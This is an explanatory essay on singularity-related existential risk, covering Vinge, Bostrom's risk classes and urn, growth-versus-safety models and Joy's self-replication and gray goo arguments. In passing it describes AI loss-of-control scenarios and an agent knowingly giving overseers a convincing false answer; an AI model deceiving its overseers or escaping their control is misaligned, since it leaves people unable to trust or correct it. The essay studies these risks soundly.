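# Existential risks and unintended consequences of a technological singularity

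## What is the technological singularity, and which risks are at issue?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. Most writers who use the term expect greater-than-human intelligence, usually artificial intelligence (AI), to drive the change. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes it for business readers as the turning point at which AI advances technology faster than humans can keep up.

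People have mostly made technology safe by trial and error. When boilers burst, engineers studied the wreckage and built better ones. This works if there is time between one change and the next, and if the first bad failure leaves someone alive to learn from it. Since the 1950s, some scientists and writers have argued that a fast enough run of inventions, or an intelligent enough machine, would remove one or both of these conditions. The result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of control over events, even if nobody wanted it. Much of the argument concerns unintended consequences, which are effects of a technology that its makers neither wanted nor planned. Other people who take the prospect just as seriously think the danger is manageable through defences, careful design, a refusal to build certain things, or the slowness with which societies adopt anything new.

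### From von Neumann to Vinge

The use of "singularity" for technological change goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who did founding work in game theory and computing and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958), for the American Mathematical Society. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was changing human life ever faster. The trend seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. For example, 1/x is defined on either side of x = 0 but has no value there. Applied to history, the term suggests that the trends and rules of thumb people live by will at some point stop working.

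This is thin evidence, because Ulam only paraphrases von Neumann in one sentence, with no argument and no mention of intelligent machines. He also records that von Neumann foresaw the events leading to the Second World War remarkably well, but after the war wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Von Neumann did publish a related worry himself. In Fortune's *Can we survive technology*, he argued that industrial growth had used up the geographical room that once made it safe.

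Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, turned the remark into a thesis. The occasion was VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told the audience that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He saw four routes:

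- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than humans
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his dates on that trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that strengthening human minds might well be easier than building an artificial one from nothing, but he was not convinced that it was safer. It might produce a small elite that still had the competitive instincts humans evolved with.

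Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die with it. Humans, Vinge argues, came to dominate the other animals because they can test changes in their heads, thousands of times faster. By analogy, a mind that ran such tests much faster again would speed up progress further, and since that progress includes making better minds, the next mind would arrive sooner. The statistician I. J. Good had called this loop an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it people would merely have more technical riches than they could absorb.

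When Vinge wrote of the end of the human era, he meant mainly that humans would no longer be in charge. A superhuman machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered extinction possible but was not sure it was the most frightening outcome, since he also imagined minds roughly equal to human ones serving as components inside larger systems. In a more hopeful scenario, humans would become their own successors. He also accepted that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed, the hardware of 1993 could have been ten orders of magnitude (ten billion times) less powerful than a brain. In that case, he thought, hardware progress would begin to flatten in the early 2000s and no superhuman intelligence would emerge.

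### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for incompatible claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, separated these claims into schools of thought in a post for the institute's blog (MIRI, 2007). He gives each school a modest core claim and a strong one. The dangers differ just as much between schools.

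*Accelerating change* is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In its strong form, change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, and a careful forecaster can predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. Accelerating change is dangerous even without superhuman machines, because laws, treaties and safety rules keep changing at their old pace while the technologies they govern change faster. A legislator who plans for as much change as the last twenty years brought will act too late. If the strong form is true, the predictable curves at least give some warning.

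Vinge's *event horizon*, named after the boundary of a black hole, is the idea that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything before. The strong form holds that such a future is absolutely unpredictable. To predict where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, for example, one must play chess as well as it does. If so, nobody could check beforehand that a plan devised by such a mind was safe. More time to study the plan might not help. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog experience, would ever arrive at a human insight.

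Taken literally, though, the strong form goes too far. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence (a mind far beyond the best humans in almost every intellectual task) would probably be dangerous is likewise predicting the outcome from its aims and abilities, so they cannot also claim that nothing about it is predictable.

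The *intelligence explosion* is the feedback loop in which smarter minds design still smarter ones. In its strong form, which Yudkowsky compares to nuclear fission, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, a hundred improvements lead to a thousand in all before the chain dies out, but above 1 the chain keeps growing until it meets a physical limit. The danger is that there will be almost no time to notice and repair a fault, and that whoever or whatever is ahead will gain a very large lead.

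The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. That forecast assumes that the future is predictable, contrary to the event horizon claim, and that engineering will keep its present pace, which an intelligence explosion would disrupt. So evidence for the singularity in one sense is not automatically evidence for it in the others. This matters again now that several technology leaders, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 477*, have announced the singularity's arrival. Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that they use the same word for different positions.

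### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for the worst outcomes in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore includes catastrophes that humanity survives but never recovers from.

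Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. He defined them in relation to posthumanity, a future stage at which intelligent beings far exceed present human capacities.

- A *bang* is a relatively sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose. A terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it shows itself and then kills most of the people it infects.
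- In a *crunch*, human life goes on but can never reach posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse and find no way back up, because earlier generations had already used the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach.
- A *shriek* is a posthuman world that realises only a sliver of what was possible and desirable. A small group in control of the first superintelligence could fix its own peculiar values on everybody.
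- A *whimper* is slow. In a race to colonise space, the winners might be those who spend everything they have on launching more colonisers, until nothing that people once cared about is left.

Bangs are easy to recognise, but identifying the other classes depends on a view of what the future ought to contain. Bostrom acknowledges this for shrieks, and it is also true of crunches, though less obvious. By his definition, a world government that permanently stopped technological progress would be an existential disaster, even if its citizens lived long and peaceful lives. Someone who would gladly accept that world will count different outcomes as dangers, and will also judge any proposal to give up a technology differently.

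In this framework, probability depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk because the decision-makers could not yet rule it out. By the same reasoning, the singularity can pose an existential risk today even if it later proves impossible. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. He offered this as a subjective opinion, without a calculation to support it.

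Researchers still use the definition in a slightly altered form. The review *Extinction of the human species* quotes Bostrom's 2013 wording, which refers to destroying humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and takes it to cover extinction, irrecoverable collapse and some stranger dystopias. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom sets the bar needlessly high and puts planet-wide violence in a lesser category if humanity survives it. Bostrom had already written that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable, and he counted a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade among the extremely horrible events that humanity could outlive. The criticism still has merit, because a category limited to disasters that humanity can't recover from can draw attention away from other terrible ones.

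### The technologies in question

Much of the debate since 2000 has been about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). Nanotechnology here means building machines and materials molecule by molecule, and robotics includes AI. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is the best-known optimist. In his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that people will merge with their machines, as Kahn recounts. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, became the best-known pessimist with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which warned that these technologies could make humans an endangered species. He said his alarm began when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998.

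Joy argued that GNR technologies were different because they would bring "accidents and abuses" within reach of individuals and small groups, whereas building a nuclear weapon takes rare material and large plants.

### Accident, misuse and systems that work as built

Accidents and misuse do not cover everything that can go wrong. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes misuse as unethical use by people, most clearly when they mean harm, and an accident as harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. It adds a third category, structural risk, and illustrates it with the railways of 1914. Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but on one prominent reading of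 the First World War, which historians still dispute, that pressure helped turn defensive decisions into a general war.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest telling the cases apart by asking whether the danger would have dropped much if one person had behaved differently. It would have if the cause was a malicious user or a careless engineer, but a structural risk would hardly change. In their military example, AI improves the tracking of missiles and submarines until a state fears losing its ability to retaliate, and so feels pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The war that followed might not involve any AI.

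More recent classifications keep this outline but change the labels. The table compares the 2019 essay with the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

| What goes wrong | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
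|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses the system to do harm | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| The system does something its makers did not intend | Accident | Misalignment or mistake | Malfunction, including loss of control |
| The system works as intended and harm follows anyway | Structural risk | Structural risk | Systemic risk |

The match is inexact in places. Shah and colleagues classify unintended behaviour by what the system knows. They call it a mistake when an AI agent burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, and misalignment when an agent gives its overseers a convincing answer it knows to be false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risk" to mean any harm from the widespread use of capable AI, including lost jobs and weakened critical thinking.

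The phrase "works as built" is also ambiguous. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked. Its program might run exactly as written, but the case still belongs with accidents and misalignment because nobody wanted that result. In structural cases, the makers and users get the result they wanted.

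Real events tend to fit more than one of these categories. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. They published the work, which Bostrom saw as a hint for anyone who wanted to do the same to human smallpox. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and the first commentators blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

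Whether to call that an accident is partly a question about blame. One commenter on AI researcher David Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* takes him to mean that much, perhaps most, of the existential risk may come from negligence, which is neither malicious nor quite accidental. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

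Competition can produce negligence of this kind on a much larger scale. Bostrom thought responsible engineers could make a species-destroying nanotechnology accident extremely improbable, for instance by building machines that cannot copy themselves or that need a chemical not found in nature, but he doubted they would always be free to take such precautions. People could in principle have used nuclear physics only for power stations, but they also built large arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert, which created a standing risk of accidental war.

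## Why would faster technological change be dangerous in itself?

In June 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union could already do each other enormous damage, and Britain was building its own nuclear weapons. Von Neumann (1955) argued that month that there would be a crisis even if nobody made a mistake, such as blundering into war, because technology was advancing too fast for a planet of limited size.

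### Running out of room

The industrial revolution kept making energy cheaper, machines easier to control and communication faster, so people could carry out large operations more quickly. According to von Neumann, the same operations mostly didn't take less and less time, because human reaction times, habits and other bodily and mental limits determine how long most things take. People used the extra speed to do bigger things in the same time, and the political and economic units affected by technology grew to match. As long as there was more territory to grow into, the world could absorb the tensions that technology created.

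But the Earth is finite, and by the 1940s that outlet was closing. The problem first appeared in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of western continental Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia could take one without collapsing. Better aircraft and nuclear weapons then made every country too small. Von Neumann feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. In a speech reprinted with the Fortune essay in his collected works, he told defence specialists that even if they knew how to counter each of an enemy's fifty possible tricks, they also had to counter them "almost at the very instant they occur".

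The dangerous techniques were also the useful ones. Von Neumann's most striking example is climate control. A thin layer of coloured matter spread over an ice field would make it reflect less sunlight and melt, at a cost he compared to building a railway system. The knowledge needed to improve one region's weather would also be useful for climatic warfare, and a change in the Arctic could alter the weather in temperate countries. He added that burning coal and oil might already have unintentionally warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He thought that the more useful a technique is, the more it can destabilise the world, and partly for that reason he expected bans on particular technologies to fail.

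John von Neumann concluded that "for progress there is no cure". He argued that safety could only be relative and would depend on a long series of small, correct decisions. He still thought humanity would probably come through, as it had before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

The first step of the argument is the easiest to question. Von Neumann offers no measurements to show that human reaction times held operations to a fixed pace, and people can automate some reactions. His essay mentions the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which controlled the engine's speed automatically. Automatic controls help when engineers know in advance what should happen, but they are much less help to a government that must decide whether an unfamiliar event is an attack.

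Forty-five years later, Joy gave a reason to expect some of those small decisions to go wrong. In a complex system, changing one part sets off a chain of changes in the others that is hard to predict, especially when people are involved. Overuse of antibiotics produced resistant bacteria. Campaigns to eliminate malarial mosquitoes with the insecticide DDT produced DDT-resistant mosquitoes, and malaria parasites became resistant to several drugs. In each case, the treatment killed the vulnerable organisms and left the resistant ones to breed.

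Joy used these cases to explain unintended consequences in general and did not blame them on speed, but speed does affect what people can do about them. When resistance takes years to spread, doctors can notice that a treatment is failing and look for another. If a new product reaches everybody before its first side effects appear, no unexposed population is left to compare with or fall back on. Resistance has not come close to ending civilisation, so Joy's cases are good evidence that surprises happen but only weak evidence of how large they can get.

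### How far behind a response can fall

If technology speeds up while society's response time stays fixed, a capability grows more before a law takes effect. Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months, and *L* months pass between the first sign of trouble and a law in force. In that time the capability doubles *L/d* times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*L/d*).

| Capability doubles every | Growth during a 4-year response | Growth during a 1-year response | Growth during a 3-month response |
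|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 2-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.04-fold |
| 12 months | 16-fold | 2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 65,536-fold | 16-fold | 2-fold |

Shortening a technology's doubling time from 12 months to three makes it advance four times as fast, but raises its total growth over any given period to the fourth power. If a law takes four years to pass, the technology would grow 65,536-fold in that time instead of 16-fold. Legislators would have to finish in three months to face no more than a doubling.

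Computing has already had doubling times in the middle of this range. Von Neumann said in his speech that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which is about a thousandfold increase in ten years. The computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to figures cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). At that rate, it grows 256-fold during a four-year response.

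The example assumes that institutions do not speed up, but governments sometimes act within weeks in an emergency. A legislature can also write a rule that covers any future system above some threshold, so that the law still applies when such a system arrives. The example also assumes that harm grows with capability. A chess program that runs 65,536 times faster harms nobody, while a method for making a pathogen might be harmless until one particular group can afford it. The table therefore measures how out of date a response could be, but the damage depends on the technology.

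### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

In his main example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. But when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, he could not yet have known how hard a bomb would be to make. If it had been easy, Szilard would have had to tell his colleagues the secret to persuade them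 to keep quiet. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot after a few cities had been destroyed.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the world as it is now, in which states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing what almost everybody condemns, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By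 devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much lower than the one for existential risk.

A black ball could be a technology that rewards whoever strikes first, as better tracking of missile submarines could, rather than one that gives everyone access to bombs. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, billions of people could cause catastrophic damage just by driving and heating their homes. The danger might also be hidden. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

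Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He finds no civilisation that its own inventions have destroyed. This is some evidence against the hypothesis, because most people could survive devastation as he defines it, so a past black ball could have left many witnesses. But this record covers only the technologies invented so far, and he attributes it to luck.

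Bostrom's urn metaphor is not by itself a reason to draw slowly. One commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* suggested that faster growth only brings the same balls out sooner, with the same chance of a black one among them. Speed matters if something else has to happen first, such as developing a vaccine or signing a treaty. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy method of causing destruction and can close when protection becomes affordable. The danger of faster change therefore depends largely on whether protection speeds up too.

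### A century in a decade

Faster technological change could be dangerous because people would have less time to respond to it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say they think much human decision-making would not speed up along with technology. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first people would walk on the Moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific, and about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a different and far riskier course.

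Faster technological change is dangerous when people and institutions can't speed up with it, a problem MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. If everything ran ten times as fast, including human thought, the same history would simply happen sooner. But human learning and conversation are hard to speed up, and many political institutions have rigid schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the last century's technology arriving at its actual pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Their argument shares von Neumann's premise that human speed is fixed but leaves out his point about geography.

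They also think such a decade is likely, because AI could do the work of researchers, including research on AI itself. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while they estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year. Discoveries increase more slowly than research effort, because the easy ones are made first and people working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for both effects, they calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold. They raise this to 10,000-fold to account for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches the human total.

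Most of that wide margin depends on the assumption that AI can do nearly all the thinking in research, since a few tasks that only people could do might delay everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years. They do not argue that fast progress is worse overall than slow progress, and an influential economic model implies that fast progress could be safer.

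### Why faster growth might be safer

A higher risk each year can still mean a lower total risk if there are fewer dangerous years. Aschenbrenner made this case in a 2020 paper suggesting that humanity might be in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but not enough wealth to spend much on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) and concluded that people who care about long-term survival should typically want technology to speed up.

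The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The area under a graph of the hazard rate over time is the cumulative risk, *X*, and the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is e^(−*X*). This chance is above zero only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep *X* finite.

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Each level adds to *X* its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there. Suppose one range of technology carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. A civilisation that takes a century to cross it adds 0.1 to *X* and has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe during the crossing. If it takes fifty years, it adds 0.05 and the chance is about 95 percent. If it stays there forever, catastrophe is eventually certain.

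All this is useless if later levels are no safer, and the simple version gives no reason to think they are. The full model supplies one by letting society pay for safety:

hazard rate = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

Here *k* is a constant, *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and *x* is the share of that maximum they actually consume. The rest goes to safety, either as spending or as output lost to bans on risky methods. Better technology raises the hazard if *x* stays the same, because α is positive. But since β is larger than α, the hazard falls if people keep their consumption constant and put all the gains from new technology into safety.

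A planner then chooses *x* to maximize welfare over time. When people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal to them, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard climbs. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more and more on safety until the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the inverted U that some economists use to describe pollution in growing economies. Faster growth brings the economy to the safe end of the curve sooner. The prospect of a richer future also gives the planner more to protect now.

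To illustrate the model, they set the present hazard at 0.1 percent a year and growth at 2 percent. In this example, the hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year technological leap raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips the risk of those ten years. They chose some of the settings for clarity, so the direction of the result matters more than its size. On the wealth effect, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) judges that models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data.

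In the model, growth makes the world safer partly because it brings severe regulation sooner, so none of this is an argument against regulation.

### When the model fails

The result depends on protection speeding up along with danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this with a case in which a safety factor improves as 1/(1 + *t*)², whatever happens to technology. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, cumulative risk comes to 2 and civilisation has about a 14 percent chance of survival. If technology speeds up to (1 + *t*)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero. A legislature that always takes four years to act, however fast technology moves, is much like that safety factor. The planner in the main model can change course immediately, which von Neumann thought people could not do.

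Growth can also help dangerous projects more than safe ones. The commenter who raised the urn cited Yudkowsky's argument about AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Yudkowsky argued that building an unsafe version is easier to divide among many people working in parallel than building a safe one, and benefits more from extra computing power. If so, general growth speeds up work on the unsafe version more than work on the safe one.

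Bad policy can also undo the result. The model assumes one planner who chooses well for everybody, but in reality rival governments and companies set safety policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a lack of coordination could keep the risk from ever falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their conclusion, but argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of growing rich sooner. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who think present policy is far from optimal even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future.

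Sometimes safety cannot keep up with the hazard, however fast or slow growth is. If β is no larger than α, even putting every gain from technology into protection will not reduce the hazard, and only giving up consumption altogether would prevent a catastrophe. Catastrophe is also certain eventually if extra consumption keeps enough of its value as people get richer, because they never become willing to spend enough on safety. In these cases, growth cannot prevent the catastrophe and may bring it sooner.

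The most serious objection to the case for speed is that developing a technology can be dangerous, apart from any danger in having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, regardless of how many others are under way, then going faster changes when a disaster might happen but not its overall probability, as in the commenter's reading of the urn. If experiments are more dangerous when many run at once, going faster increases the total risk. For example, if the yearly hazard rises with the square of the speed, doubling the pace quadruples the hazard each year and halves the number of years, so the total hazard doubles. Safety spending can offset part of this increase. Some protections cover every laboratory in a city at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, while others, such as safety equipment, have to be bought for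 each laboratory. The 2024 model overemphasises the first kind.

In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. It can also be finite, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), because beyond some speed the added transition risk outweighs the benefit of leaving dangerous states sooner. The model cannot determine that speed, which is an empirical question.

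Gan applies the same distinction to AI in a model where an AI system poses some danger for every month it operates and some for every step to a stronger system. Safety research reduces both. In the full-speed scenario, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control. If the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the original path, the chance can fall to 8 percent. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Slowing down without doing that research would increase the risk in Gan's model, because it adds months of exposure without making any step safer.

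## Could self-replicating technology get out of control?

Most technologies spread only as fast as people can build them. A machine or organism that copies itself needs no factory, and its numbers can double in minutes. Joy's 2000 essay centres on self-replication, and the best-known disaster scenario in the debate, "gray goo", depends on it.

### How Joy came to write his essay

Joy was an unlikely critic of technology. He had developed an early version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student, helped found the computer company Sun Microsystems and worked on the programming language Java. Markoff (2000) noted in a news report on the essay that such warnings had until then typically come from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream.

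The 1998 meeting in the hotel bar took place during Telecosm, a technology conference where Joy and Kurzweil were both speakers. Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle from that day's panel. Kurzweil predicted that people would merge with robots, but Searle thought they could not because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered conscious robots science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor, and he took home part of Kurzweil's next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

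One passage in it troubled Joy more than the rest. It described people handing over so many decisions to machines that they could no longer safely switch them off. The author, named only on the next page, was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning, and began showing the passage to friends. Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

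Joy did not find this comforting. He remembered Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist releases a plague in revenge for the senseless murder of his family. Joy wrote that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. Then in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from individual molecules had become practical. Joy had set nanotechnology aside years earlier because physicists had persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon. He now went back to the book that had first excited him about it and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

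### Why copying changes the threat

Joy grouped robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines together because all of them could replicate, though the engineering behind them has little in common. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but "one bot can become many".

A state that wants to destroy ten cities with nuclear weapons has to build at least ten bombs, but someone with a replicator has to make only one, because it makes the others from materials around it. The main obstacle is then getting the design, which people can copy almost for free. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected it to give individuals extreme power.

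The risk that someone will use such a weapon grows with the number of people who could build it, even if nobody becomes more malicious. Suppose that each person with the ability has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any given year. If a hundred people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them uses it in a year is about 0.01 percent. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63 percent.

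Joy also worried that GNR technologies were harder to watch and stop than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, because companies were developing them for profit, while governments had developed the weapons largely in their own laboratories. He doubted that there would be much warning. The Manhattan Project ended in a large and difficult final step, the first bomb test, but the breakthrough to uncontrolled replication might come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had.

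The weak point in Joy's argument is his claim that knowledge alone would be enough. A person with perfect instructions still needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and Joy himself noted that earlier biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. His argument therefore depends on a forecast that these other requirements will become cheap. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, usually by insisting that the next generation of it was really different. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but it does not address the specific difference Joy had named. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* came closer to answering him by questioning feasibility. Joy had cited the discovery that a small protein fragment can help to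 make copies of itself, which the article described as still a very long way from a self-replicating machine.

### Gray goo

The book Joy reread was *Engines of Creation* (1986), by K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to popularise nanotechnology. Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines smaller than a cell that would build things by placing molecules one at a time. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his account of how an assembler might copy itself. A mechanical arm about a hundred atoms long picks up molecules from a conveyor. A device behind the arm reads a tape, and the pattern on the tape controls where the arm puts each molecule. If the tape describes the assembler, the reader, the other machinery and the tape itself, the product is a second replicator.

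Drexler estimated that the parts would come to less than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, the machine would take 1,000 seconds to copy itself, or just under 17 minutes. Bacteria in good conditions take about as long. If every copy starts copying at once, the population after *t* seconds is

*N* = 2^(*t*/1000)

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings, and 2^36 is about 69 billion.

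These 69 billion machines would be almost invisible. A machine made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so all of them together would weigh between one and two milligrams. Another eight hours of doubling would bring the total to about a tonne, which agrees with Drexler's remark that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day. If nothing interfered, they would contain as much carbon as all life on Earth about 29 hours after the start, although their total weight would have been less than a tonne for more than half of that time.

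Drexler feared that tough, omnivorous replicators could blow about like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem because the replicators could outcompete all other life and still be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass, though they need not be gray or gooey.

The arithmetic holds only if the supply of chemicals never runs out. By the same reasoning, a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in under two days. Bacteria have had billions of years to do this and haven't, so something must limit their growth.

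### What stops the doubling

Within weeks of Joy's essay, Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out what would stop the machines. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) uses "ecophagy" to mean eating the living environment. Freitas began with a faster replicator than Drexler's, made of about 70 million atoms and able to copy itself in 100 seconds. If such machines were spread evenly over the Earth and met no obstacles, they could convert the biosphere into copies of themselves in about two hours.

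Distance is one obstacle to runaway replication. Tiny machines can't fly much faster than the wind carries them, at about 10 metres per second, so replicators from a single site would need about a month to reach the far side of the planet. Growth also slows if only the machines at the edge of a patch have material left to use, because the patch then spreads outwards at a steady speed and its area grows with the square of time instead of exponentially. These limits protect well against a laboratory accident, which starts in one place, but much less well against an attack. Somebody who released replicators at 10,000 evenly spaced sites would cut the month to about six hours.

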